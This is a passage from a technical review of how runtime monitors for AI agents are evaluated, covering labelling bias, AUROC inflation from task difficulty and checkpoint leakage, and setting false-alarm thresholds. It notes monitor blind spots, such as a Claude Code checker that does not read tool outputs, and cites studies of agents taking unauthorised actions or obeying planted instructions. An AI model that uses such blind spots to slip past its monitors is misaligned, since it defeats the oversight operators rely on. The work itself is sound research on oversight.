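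Both biases could affect someone labelling the sales run. Hindsight bias would lead the labeller to think that the currency problem was likely all along and that the agent should have foreseen it. Outcome bias would lead the labeller to call the script at step 3 careless, even though they would not have objected to the same script if every region had turned out to report in dollars.

A labeller who has to find the cause of a failure should use the outcome, because a wrong total is evidence that something went wrong. Knowing the outcome becomes a source of bias when the labeller is supposed to estimate what an observer could have known at step 3. High agreement between labellers does not guard against this bias, because people who all know the outcome may all make the same mistake.

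Replacing people with models may help with hindsight bias, but the evidence so far comes from simpler tasks. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes, and asked how likely each outcome was. In separate conversations, Jhang told the models what had happened and asked them to set it aside and estimate the chances from the situation alone. Estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash fell slightly. Removing the instruction to ignore the outcome raised estimates by 3.93 percentage points for Sonnet and 0.85 points for one of the Gemini settings.

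That is reassuring about short everyday stories, but a labeller of agent runs has to find an error in a long log. Jhang also cites work on clinical timelines in which models' judgements did shift with the outcome. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics test, which is closer to labelling, the models flagged flawed solutions far less often when told that the answers were correct. A warning may not prevent this kind of influence, so hiding the outcome is safer than asking a labeller to ignore it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined whether a record of earlier scores sways a model's own scoring, and found that neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect on the model and task tested.

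### Why a blamed step can come before any possible alarm

Even an unbiased labeller can blame a step at which no monitor had enough information to detect a mistake. A second sales run could be identical to the first until step 9, when the note confirms that every region reports in dollars. The agent would run the same script and deliver the right total.

Since a monitor must treat matching prefixes alike, an alarm at step 5 of the failing run means an alarm at step 5 of the successful one. A monitor that makes random choices has the same chance of raising an alarm in each, however clever it is:

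Pr(alarm before the fact appears | bad run) = Pr(alarm before the fact appears | good run)

Before that point, the monitor's recall on such pairs equals its false-alarm rate, and its AUROC is 0.5. If nothing distinguished the 100 failing runs from the 900 good ones during the first six steps, a monitor that raised alarms in 5% of the good runs in those steps would catch about five of the failing runs.

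Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, built pairs of agent tasks that differ in one fact, such as a line in a policy, which determines whether the agent may take a certain action. They used a probe on the agent's internal activations to forecast unauthorised actions. Before the agent read the fact, the probe's AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.51, about chance, as expected. It was only 0.580 right after the agent read the fact, and 0.941 once the agent had finished reasoning and was about to act. A monitor therefore can't tell the two runs apart before the fact appears, and it may have to wait longer to raise a reliable alarm.

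The limit is stricter for a monitor that sees less than the full prefix. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) gives the general rule that if two prefixes look the same to a monitor but require different answers, the monitor cannot get both right. For example, Anthropic's checker for Claude Code does not read tool outputs. If two runs differ only in a tool output, the checker can't tell them apart until the agent acts on that output or the user mentions it.

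A monitor can still estimate risk. If scripts that skip the currency check lead to a wrong total 30% of the time, a monitor can reasonably give step 3 a score of 0.3. But if it raises an alarm at every such script, 70% of those alarms will be false. An evaluator who expects an alarm at step 3 only in the failing run is asking for the impossible. Recording an alarm at step 9 as six steps late penalises the monitor for not acting on evidence it did not yet have.

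### Labels that a live monitor could match

The simplest remedy is to label the run twice. On the first pass, the labeller reads one step at a time and decides after each whether there is now good reason to intervene. The evaluator hides the outcome, the later steps and the length of the run. The set also needs to include successful runs, because in a collection made up only of failures, such as Who&When, the labeller knows before opening a run that it failed.

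On the second pass, the labeller sees the outcome and looks for the cause. This pass is necessary because some errors are invisible without the answer. The labeller also records the first step at which the monitor's own input contained evidence of the problem. For the sales run, the record might look like this:

| What the labeller records | Step | Outcome hidden? |
|---|---|---|
| First good reason to intervene | 10 | Yes |
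| First visible evidence of the problem | 9 | No |
| Decisive error | 3 | No |
| Wrong total delivered | 12 | No |

Step 9 is the earliest point at which a monitor could distinguish this run from the matching successful run, but the agent might still have fixed the script then. By step 10 it had ignored the note. A live monitor should have to match the first two rows, while the third is more useful to whoever repairs the agent. A monitor may detect a pattern that a person overlooks, so it could do better than the blind labeller.

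Narrower rules can limit the outcome's influence on labels when two annotation passes would be too expensive. Wang and colleagues let annotators read the full run but required them to categorize each error by what the agent did wrong at that step, regardless of how much harm resulted. In *TrajAudit*, annotators wrote corrected steps without consulting the reference solution.

Evaluators should report how well labellers agreed on the onset before discussing their differences, using measures such as the share of exact matches and the typical distance between the chosen steps. The annotators for *CUADebug* initially chose the same step in 85.8% of runs. Measuring agreement on individual prefix labels gives higher figures, because two labellers who choose onsets three steps apart in a 30-step run still agree on 90% of its prefixes. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, the model's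 prefix labels matched the human ones 89.8% of the time, but its chosen step was more than one step away from the human choice in 20% of runs.

Choosing one official step for each run can also hide real ambiguity. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats disagreement between annotators as information worth keeping. An evaluator who keeps every annotator's answer can check how much the results depend on whose label is used. *LongRCA Bench* did this for 294 runs and six attribution methods, repeatedly picking one annotator's label for each run and scoring all the methods against those labels. If two monitors swap ranks in such a test, the labels are too uncertain to show which one is better.

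## Choosing which runs, and which moments in them, to compare

Once the recorded runs have labels, the evaluator has to decide which to compare and at what point in each to read the monitor's score. AUROC depends heavily on both decisions. Even a monitor that reads only the prefix can get an inflated AUROC if the checkpoint reveals how long the run will last. It can also score well by recognising hard tasks rather than noticing that a particular run is going wrong.

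### Checkpoints set as a share of the run

Researchers often score a monitor when each run is, say, 25% or 50% complete, which puts short and long runs on one scale. *Last Step Matters* measured progress this way and kept only runs of at least 11 steps to cover its 11 checkpoints adequately.

A checkpoint set at a fixed percentage of a run's length can't be located during a live run, and it also leaks the final length to the predictor. If every run is cut at 25%, the prefix of an 80-step run has 20 steps and the prefix of a 12-step run has 3, so multiplying by four gives the final length. Where failing runs tend to be longer, a predictor can score well by assigning higher risk to longer prefixes. It can do this without counting steps, because a longer prefix also contains more searches, edits and error messages.

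Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this leak in Automata, a predictor from *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026). Cho and colleagues reduce each message in a run to an activity, such as searching or editing, and map which activities follow which. They then train a classifier on features such as how often the agent returns to each activity and how unusual its moves are. *Automata from Agent Traces* reports an AUROC of 0.799 on finished runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent. The original code was unavailable, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the predictor from its description and got 0.806, which suggests that their copy is faithful.

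| What the predictor used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The first 25% of each run | 0.630 |
| A fixed number of turns, giving similar evidence | 0.566 |
| A fixed number of tokens | 0.571 |
| The run's final length and nothing else | 0.614 |

About half of the predictor's early advantage over guessing disappeared when the checkpoint no longer revealed a run's final length. Final length alone, with no information about what the agent was doing, did almost as well as the predictor did at 25%.

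A monitor can, however, use a run's length so far without hindsight. If a run has reached step 60, that is part of the prefix, and it may be a useful sign of trouble. The monitor can also use the share of a fixed budget spent so far. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives each coding agent at most 100 steps and tells the monitor what fraction of the 100 the agent has used, so 20% always means step 20.

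Once a run ends, evaluators can also use a percentage to describe how far through it the alarm came. Cho and colleagues report that a simple monitor with two fixed rules raised its alarm 32% of the way through SWE-agent runs on average. That use is legitimate, since the rules didn't depend on the percentage. Their AUROC of 0.66 is more doubtful, because it comes from a 25% checkpoint.

### Runs that end before the checkpoint

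An alternative is to score every run at a fixed step, such as the fifth or the twentieth, but short runs then drop out. Of the 80,036 SWE-agent runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, 77,951 were still in the test at turn 5, 63,657 at turn 10 and 35,554 at turn 20. At those turns, the AUROC of a predictor trained on the agent's behaviour was 0.686, 0.722 and 0.746. It may have risen because the predictor had more evidence or because the set of runs had changed.

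Suppose that an agent sometimes gives up at step 8, and that at step 5 these failed runs look just like successful ones. The monitor doesn't detect them, and by step 10 they have ended and are no longer scored. The AUROC is therefore higher at step 10 than at step 5, even though the monitor has become no better at catching failures.

One remedy is to follow a fixed cohort. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues took the 63,657 runs that reached turn 10 and scored the same runs at each earlier checkpoint. When they compared good and bad runs only within the same task and model, AUROC rose from 0.509 at turn 1 to 0.598 at turn 10. Dropout could not have caused this rise, so the evidence of failure grew as the runs went on.

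A fixed cohort also uses hindsight, because at turn 1 nobody knows which runs will reach turn 10. The cohort's score can show whether a signal grows, but an operator who wants to know how well a monitor will do at turn 1 needs the score for every run that was live then. An evaluator should report both scores, along with the number of runs left at each checkpoint and the number of failed runs that had already ended.

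Limited computing power can also be a reason to exclude runs. To save memory, the same researchers left out runs of more than 16,000 tokens when they tested probes on internal activations. They excluded these runs entirely instead of truncating them, because truncation would have made the prefix depend on the run's final length. This avoids the leak, but the results apply only to runs of 16,000 tokens or fewer.

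### A predictor that never reads the run

The choice of runs can matter even more than the choice of moment. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the example of two tasks from Django, a framework for building websites. The same agent and model attempted each task ten times, solving django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. Now take a predictor that ignores the run and gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the first task and 0.9 for the second. There are ten failing and ten successful runs, which make 100 pairs:

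| Failing run | Successful run | Pairs | Does the failing run score higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| django-10973 | django-10914 | 9 × 9 = 81 | Yes |
| django-10914 | django-10973 | 1 × 1 = 1 | No |
| django-10914 | django-10914 | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie |
| django-10973 | django-10973 | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie |

Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. Within either task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50.

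With an alarm threshold of 0.5, this predictor would flag all ten attempts at django-10973 and none at django-10914. Its 90% recall and 10% false-alarm rate would look excellent in a results table. But the alarm would sound before the agent had done anything, and again on every retry. An operator who stopped every flagged run would never get the one successful solution to django-10973, and would have no warning of the one failure on django-10914.

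Task difficulty is still not a form of hindsight, because an operator can estimate it before a run begins. If the agent has failed nine earlier attempts at a task, the operator can know that before the tenth. The wording of a task helps too. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor that uses only fixed properties of the task and scores 0.841 on unseen coding tasks. Such estimates help operators decide which tasks to attempt, which model to use or when to call in a person. In the same study's replays of recorded runs, they helped more than stopping runs early, but they cannot show that the current run is failing.

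A difficulty estimate uses hindsight if it draws on attempts that had not yet happened or on the outcome of the run it is scoring. The researchers checked the second case on tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with about four attempts each. The median AUROC across 18 test groups was 0.954 when each task's failure rate included the run being scored, and 0.855 when it came only from the other attempts.

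A monitor that watches the run has to be compared with a cheaper alternative, an estimate of the task's difficulty made before the run starts. This applies even if the operator attempts each task only once. If 90% of flagged runs fail, stopping them saves that operator money whether the monitor detected a mistake or a hard task, but a difficulty estimate could have given the same warning before the agent spent anything.

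### Splitting the pooled score

The usual AUROC, which mixes runs from all tasks, is called the pooled AUROC. Within-task AUROC compares only good and bad runs of the same task by the same model. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues show how the two are related:

A_pool = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross

Here A_cross is the AUROC for pairs that differ in task, model or both, and *w* is the share of all pairs in which task and model are the same. If *F* is the number of failing runs for one combination of task and model, and *S* the number of successful ones, then

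w = (sum of F × S over all combinations) / (all failing runs × all successful runs)

In the Django example, *w* is 18/100 and A_cross is 81/82, or about 0.988. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90, as before.

With more tasks, *w* becomes tiny, because each run is compared with far more runs of other tasks than of its own. The researchers calculated *w* for four collections of repeated attempts: SWE-agent, SWE-rebench, LiveClawBench and Latent Programming Horizons. LiveClawBench covers ten domains of assistant work, and the other three consist of coding tasks.

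| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1 | 0.0034% |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 | 0.0088% |
| Latent Programming Horizons (Laguna-XS.2 runs) | 5,000 | 500 | 1 | 0.068% |

In every row, more than 99.93% of the pairs combine different tasks or different models. In rows with only one model, all of those pairs combine different tasks. In LiveClawBench, some of them differ only in the model, but that seems to matter little. A predictor given only each task's difficulty tier and domain had a pooled AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.568 for one given only the model's name.

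The Laguna runs show how little a pooled score reflects within-task skill. If a monitor went from guessing within each task to ranking every same-task pair correctly, and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.00068 × 0.5 = 0.00034, which is too small to notice in a results table.

Pooled scores can favour the wrong monitor. On LiveClawBench, the predictor that used only task information could not distinguish between attempts at the same task, yet it scored 0.134 better than the predictor that read the run.

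### Published monitors within a task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested their own predictors and several existing monitors both ways. Their "difficulty oracle" scores each run by the failure rate of the same model's other attempts at the same task. It is useful for comparison but not as a monitor, since some of those attempts may have come after the run.

| Predictor and what it had read | Collection | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
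|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty oracle, nothing from the run | SWE-agent | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Task text and code repository only | SWE-agent | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| Agent's behaviour, 2 turns | SWE-agent | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Agent's behaviour, 5 turns | SWE-agent | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Agent's behaviour, 20 turns | SWE-agent | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Automata, 1 turn | SWE-agent | 0.565 | 0.507 |
| EarlyEval, nothing from the run | SWE-rebench | up to 0.72 | 0.500 |
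| EarlyEval, finished run | SWE-rebench | up to 0.77 | below 0.58 |

Leaving out the run being scored distorts the oracle's within-task AUROC. The one failed attempt at django-10914 would get a failure rate of 0/9, because the other nine succeeded, while each success would get 1/9. Every failure would then rank below every success, making the AUROC 0 purely because of the arithmetic. The researchers therefore used the task's ordinary average for the within-task score, which gives the neutral value of 0.5.

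*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making benchmarks cheaper to run. The method stops a run once it can predict the outcome with enough confidence, which saved 13% to 26% of the agents' steps, with 89% to 97% of predictions correct. Its use of task difficulty, and even features of the reference solution, is reasonable for estimating an agent's average score. The re-evaluation shows only that its success does not extend to identifying which attempts at a task are failing. Through the first five steps, its within-task AUROC on SWE-rebench stayed between 0.45 and 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

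Dubey's monitor, which was trained only on healthy runs, did no better early on. Its pooled AUROC on SWE-rebench was between 0.44 and 0.55 through thirty steps, and its within-task AUROC later reached 0.55 to 0.57.

Early predictions from the models' internal activations were also barely better than chance within tasks. The researchers replayed the Latent Programming Horizons runs through the two models that had produced them and trained probes on the activations after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10. Within-task AUROC averaged 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On the Laguna runs, a baseline that used only the number of tokens and turns so far had a higher pooled score than the best probe at all four checkpoints, but scored only 0.502 to 0.503 within tasks.

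These results don't rule out a weak early signal. The Laguna test was large enough to exclude a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but 0.53 remains possible. Wrong outcome labels would also pull the measured score towards 0.5, although the researchers estimate that the labels are too accurate to have masked a true score near 0.6.

### Later steps and weaker models

Early within-task scores were mostly between 0.50 and 0.55. On SWE-agent the score reached 0.653 by turn 20, though that figure covers fewer runs than the earlier ones. On SWE-rebench the within-task score stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from turn 2 to turn 20, while the pooled score was between 0.660 and 0.672.

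Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues think the strength of the agent's model explains part of the difference. In the SWE-agent runs, which used Llama-3 models, the within-task AUROC at turn 10 was 0.636 for the smallest model (8 billion parameters) and 0.569 for the largest (405 billion). SWE-rebench used a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. Among the 17 models in LiveClawBench, the AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest, and the correlation between capability and predictability was −0.66.

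This pattern would matter a lot to anyone monitoring current models, because a monitor tested on a weak agent could fail on its successor. But the LiveClawBench evidence is thin. It contains 1,000 same-task pairs, or about 59 per model, so any one model's score could easily be far off. The models also differ in ways other than capability, and the researchers present the result as an association.

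Training a predictor directly to rank runs of the same task helped a little. It scored 0.526, 0.535 and 0.547 at turns 1, 3 and 5 of the SWE-agent runs.

### The same problem in reasoning traces

The same question arises for a language model's written reasoning on a single problem. Some researchers have reported that probes can predict a wrong answer from the first few tokens of that reasoning. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) tested whether problem difficulty could explain such results.

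Bulut began with 192,315 public solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and scored each one by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded. This score uses nothing from the solution itself, and for 92% of the problems it is based on only one other attempt. Its AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 Bulut found in published work on probes.

The next test used 128 mathematics problems, each with 256 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter model. Bulut trained a probe on the activations from the first four tokens, following a published method that had scored 0.84. The probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong solutions to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496 and remained indistinguishable from chance at all ten checkpoints up to token 512.

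The pooled score also fell quickly, to 0.586 by token 16. Solutions dropping out can't explain this, because the set of solutions did not change until after token 128. Bulut's explanation is that the first activations still contain information about the question, including its difficulty, and that this information fades as the model writes.

Bulut did find some real evidence of failure by training a separate probe for each problem. For three of the 22 problems, the probe's AUROC at the fourth token was between 0.78 and 0.92. In two of these, the wrong solutions were four to six times shorter than the right ones because the model had answered without reasoning. But the three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. The study's main limits are that these tests cover only one small model and mathematics, and that Bulut recovered the activations by running the solutions through a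 compressed copy of the model.

Bulut also offers a method for data with only one attempt per problem, where *w* is zero and a within-task score can't be calculated. The evaluator trains a baseline on the question alone, then measures how much the monitor's evidence adds to it. In Bulut's own test with two small models, a baseline using the problem's difficulty level, topic and simple text features scored 0.83. Adding signals from the first 512 tokens raised this to 0.85. The test set was small, and the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

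### Results that seem to disagree

Two other studies report more success at predicting failure during a run. Wang and colleagues trained a small monitor that reads the task and the agent's last eight steps. On 100 unseen coding tasks with five runs each, it caught 30.5% of the failing runs with the false-alarm rate capped at 5%, compared with 19.8% for a rule based only on the number of steps.

They took more care than most to account for difficulty. They trained the monitor partly on pairs of good and bad runs of the same task at a similar step, and it raises no alarms in the first 20 steps. They also estimated progress by running the project's tests on the agent's unfinished code, and used these estimates as extra training labels. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues consider this work consistent with their own findings, since they too found stronger signals later in a run.

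One of Wang and colleagues' checks suggests that much of the monitor's recall still comes from task difficulty. When they removed the recent steps from the monitor's input, recall fell from 30.5% to 22.8%. The recent steps clearly help, but the monitor kept about three quarters of its recall with little input beyond the task description and the step count. Wang and colleagues do not report a within-task AUROC, which would show how much the monitor's performance depends on the run itself.

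The other study, *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found the signal much earlier. It used probes that read an agent's activations after each round of interaction. On TextCraft, a text game about crafting items, the probes' AUROC after one round was 0.86 for one model and 0.81 for another.

Ruan and colleagues tested each probe only on tasks it had not seen in training. This stops the probe from memorising particular tasks, but it can still learn what hard tasks have in common, and task difficulty could account for much of the first-round score. Scores from the second round on are also harder to interpret because they cover only the runs still going, and over a third of all runs finished within two rounds.

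Ruan and colleagues' results on WebShop, a simulated online store, are harder to explain by task difficulty alone. The AUROC for one model rose from 0.591 after the first round to 0.896 after the third, although the tasks had not changed. The agent may have begun to make visible mistakes, or its first search results may have revealed which requests were hard. The models are also small, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and failures may be easier to predict in weak agents. Ruan and colleagues ran each task four or eight times, so they could calculate the within-task score from data they already have.

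### How many repeated attempts to collect

A within-task score needs tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. If it solves a task with probability *q*, the chance of seeing both outcomes in *r* attempts is

1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r

If an agent solves a task 90% of the time, the chance of seeing both a success and a failure is 27% in three attempts and 65% in ten. A within-task AUROC excludes tasks that the agent always solves or always fails, however many attempts it makes, so evaluators should report how many tasks the score covers.

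Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also give a formula for how much the within-task AUROC would vary by luck if the monitor were only guessing. With *F* failures and *S* successes for each task, the standard deviation is

√(sum of F × S × (F + S + 1) / 12) / (sum of F × S)

For the two Django tasks, the standard deviation of a guessing monitor's score is 0.23, so such a monitor could easily score 0.7. With a hundred tasks that had the same nine-to-one split, the standard deviation would fall to 0.032, which is still too large to reliably distinguish a true score of 0.55 from guessing.

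## Setting the alarm threshold in advance and counting false alarms per run

AUROC, whether pooled or within-task, measures how well a monitor's scores rank runs. An operator also needs an alarm threshold, and has to choose it before seeing the runs it will apply to. An evaluator with finished runs can choose the threshold after seeing their outcomes. The recall and false-alarm rate then depend on hindsight, even if the monitor read only prefixes of the runs.

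### Thresholds picked on the test runs

Anomaly detection researchers commonly try every possible threshold on the test data and report the highest F1, the score that combines precision and recall. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes the result as an upper limit that assumes perfect tuning. Evaluators can also report the highest accuracy found this way.

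Choosing the threshold after seeing the results can make even a worthless monitor look useful. Suppose a monitor gives random scores to five failing runs and five good ones. A threshold fixed in advance would classify about 50% of the runs correctly on average, while the best threshold for those ten runs would classify about 65% correctly. This is because a random order usually has a point above which failing runs outnumber good ones, and the evaluator can set the threshold there. With 50 runs of each kind, the best threshold would classify about 56% correctly.

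A large test set therefore reduces this error. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) checked for the error by picking the threshold on some of the test days and applying it to the others, and F1 hardly changed.

Having more test runs doesn't help if later runs differ from them, though, and the threshold with the best F1 depends on how common failure is. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting statements that a language model has made up, such statements appeared in 93% of the answers about science but 2.5% of the answers to common-sense questions. Thresholds tuned on subjects where made-up statements were frequent had an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on similar subjects. On the common-sense questions their F1 was 0.06, and flagging every answer would have scored 0.05.

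Test outcomes can also influence an evaluation before anyone sets a threshold. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) compares two ways of choosing which saved version of a trained anomaly detector to test. Across 12 detectors, picking the version that did best on the test labels gave an average score 5.12 points higher than taking the last version saved.

*Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) defends the best-F1 method on the grounds that a poor rule for setting thresholds could otherwise make a good score look bad. This is reasonable for comparing scores, but an operator shouldn't expect to achieve the best F1 in practice. The best F1 is more useful as a diagnosis, as in *CRAFTIIF* (2026). If it is much higher than the F1 at the threshold in use, the threshold is wrong. If even the best F1 is low, the score can't separate good cases from bad ones at any threshold.

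### Fixing the threshold beforehand

To avoid hindsight, an evaluator needs good runs that are separate from both the training runs and the test runs. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a false-alarm budget, such as 5% of good runs. The right figure depends on what false alarms and missed failures cost.
2. Apply the finished monitor to the separate good runs and record the highest score in each.
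3. Set the threshold so that few enough of these highest scores exceed it.
4. Freeze the threshold, apply it to the test runs, and report the false-alarm rate and recall that result, even if the budget is broken.

Huang and colleagues followed this procedure with a 10% budget. With 99 good runs, their rule would put the threshold just above the 90th-lowest score. A new good run's score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions among those scores, and ten of them are above the 90th, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%.

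That guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of calibration runs, so the false-alarm rate can exceed the budget with any particular set. On WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, the actual rate averaged 7.2% to 9.1%, depending on how far ahead the monitor was predicting. On the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench, it averaged 10.8% to 13.1% and exceeded the budget in all 18 training runs. Those runs share the same data split, so they are not independent evidence. Huang and colleagues publish all these rates, which show that some of the recall on τ²-Bench came from exceeding the budget.

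Scores with few distinct values cause a different problem. If many good runs share the top score, a monitor with a threshold just above that score never raises an alarm, and one with a threshold just below it raises more false alarms than the budget allows. Huang and colleagues had this problem with two of the older methods they used for comparison, and had to replace the methods' usual scores with finer ones. A language model that rates risk from 1 to 5 could have the same problem.

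Evaluators sometimes set the threshold on the same data they score, so that two products have the same false-alarm rate. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own security product, does this for some comparisons. The vendor acknowledges that this is "double-dipping" and slightly overstates its results, and it uses a threshold set on separate data for its headline figure.

### Counting per step, per run or per task

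The procedure controls false alarms per run because each good run contributes a single number, its highest score. A threshold set on individual steps gives a very different rate. Suppose that the monitor flags 5% of the steps in good runs and that the steps are independent. The chance that a ten-step run gets through without an alarm is 0.95^10 = 59.9%, so the false-alarm rate per run is

1 − 0.95^10 = 40.1%

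Gao gives the equivalent figures for runs of five and twenty steps as 22.6% and 64.2%.

In the 1,000-run example, a 5% rate per run meant 45 false alarms among the 900 good runs. A 5% rate per step would mean about 361. If the monitor still caught 90 of the 100 failing runs, precision would fall from 67% to 20% (90/451).

Real steps are rarely independent. An odd but harmless task may look suspicious from start to finish, in which case many false alarms fall in the same few runs. If each of *n* steps has a false-alarm probability *p*, all that can be said without knowing how the steps are related is

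p ≤ false-alarm rate per run ≤ min(1, n × p)

The false alarm rate per run is lowest when every run with a false alarm has one at every step, and highest when no run has more than one. With ten steps per run and a 5% false alarm rate at each step, the rate per run could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. In the example, that range gives 45 to 450 false alarms and a precision of 67% down to 17%. Collecting more steps doesn't narrow the range unless the evaluator also records which steps belong to the same run.

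The formula converts published false alarm rates per action into rates per run. Anthropic's checker for Claude Code needlessly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. In runs of 50 harmless actions, it would interrupt 18% of runs if its errors were independent, and between 0.4% and 20% whether or not they were.

Dividing the allowed false-alarm rate for a run by its number of steps keeps the run within that rate however the steps are related, but it requires knowing the run's length in advance, which nobody does. A threshold with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per step keeps ten-step runs within 5%, but could raise false alarms in up to 25% of 50-step runs. Setting the threshold from the highest score in each complete good run accounts for both run length and dependence between steps, provided that future runs resemble the calibration runs. Sequential testing instead provides a threshold that stays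 valid at every step.

The right unit may also be larger than a run. If a system retries a failed task up to ten times, and a person has to investigate every task that triggers an alarm, the operator should set its false-alarm limit per task, because each retry is another chance for a false alarm.

### How many good runs calibration takes

The obvious way to set a threshold, choosing one that exactly 5% of the calibration runs exceed, often gives a true false-alarm rate above 5%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested this rule in a simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They drew 1,000 samples, each with about 500 good cases, and set a threshold on each. Only about half of the thresholds had a true false-alarm rate of 5% or less. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several parts of the sample, did no better.

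An operator who wants more than an even chance of staying within budget has to set a stricter threshold, and that takes a minimum number of good runs. The strictest threshold that *m* good runs can supply is the highest score found in any of them. Now consider the score that exactly 5% of all good runs would exceed. The threshold is too low only if all *m* calibration runs happened to fall below that score. Each run does so with probability 0.95, so if the runs are independent, the chance that they all do is 0.95^m. For a budget α and an accepted risk δ of breaking it, the requirement is

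(1 − α)^m ≤ δ, which gives m ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α)

With a 5% budget and 95% confidence, α and δ are both 0.05. Since 0.95^58 is 5.1% and 0.95^59 is 4.8%, the minimum is 59 good runs. Keeping to the budget only on average takes far fewer, as the rule in Schirmer and colleagues shows:

| False-alarm budget | Good runs needed to keep it on average | Good runs needed to keep it with 95% confidence |
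|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With 19 good runs and a 5% budget, the true false-alarm rate averages 5%, but there is a 38% chance (0.95^19) that it is higher. Schirmer and colleagues recommend the stricter guarantee when a single violation would have serious consequences and there are enough runs to support it. In their tests on mathematics problems, using it meant catching fewer wrong answers.

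The minimum number of runs supports only the most cautious threshold, and more runs allow a lower one. In one test, Gao had 372 good cases and could set the threshold at the 12th-highest score for a 5% false-alarm budget. Eleven of those cases, or 3%, scored above it. The margin between 3% and 5% gives confidence that the false-alarm rate on new cases will also stay within the budget.

The 59 good runs do not guarantee any level of recall, since a threshold can meet the false-alarm limit and still miss every failure. The runs also have to be independent, so ten attempts at one task do not count as ten independent runs. The calculation applies only to future runs from the same mix as the calibration runs.

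That last condition often fails. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. They used 200 curated instructions to set thresholds meant to flag no more than 5% of harmless prompts. One detector then flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model it was protecting. Setting the threshold with 200 real users' prompts instead led to fewer false alarms, so the sample size was not the cause.

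When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the threshold on real users' prompts, the false alarm rate returned to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but for the Llama-2 model, average detection across twelve kinds of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the original detection rate had depended on a threshold that raised more false alarms than an operator would have accepted. These results are for single prompts, and an agent's runs can vary in more ways, including which tools it has and how long it works.

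### Gao's audit of four monitors

A monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. Suppose that in the 1,000-run example every failing run scores higher than 810 of the good runs but lower than the other 90. The AUROC is 0.90. A 5% budget allows only 45 false alarms, so the threshold has to be above the score of every failing run. The monitor would catch no failing runs at that budget but all of them at 10%, which allows 90 false alarms.

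One attack that Tehabsim and colleagues tested comes close to this. The detector had an AUROC of 0.942 on it and caught 11.4% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. At a false-alarm rate of 7.6%, it would have caught them all.

Gao looked for the same gap in monitors that use a model's internal activations. The audit covers four settings, and in each one the threshold had to keep to its budget with 95% confidence:

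- Models Under Pressure, where the monitor has to recognise high-stakes requests.
- LASR, where it predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, before the model starts to answer.
- AgentDojo, where it predicts whether an agent will obey instructions that an attacker has planted.
- ST-WebAgentBench, where it predicts failure by an agent that uses customer-management software.

In the first two settings, the table shows a monitor that combines activations with the visible text. The other rows show monitors that use activations alone.

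| Setting | Good units for calibration | AUROC | False alarms and detection, 5% budget | False alarms and detection, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% and 64.2% | 2.3% and 74.2% |
| LASR | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% and 71.9% | 9.1% and 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, last token | 100 | 0.803 | 0% and 5.3% | 18.7% and 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, average of all tokens | 100 | 0.922 | 0% and 0% | 0% and 10.5% |
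| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

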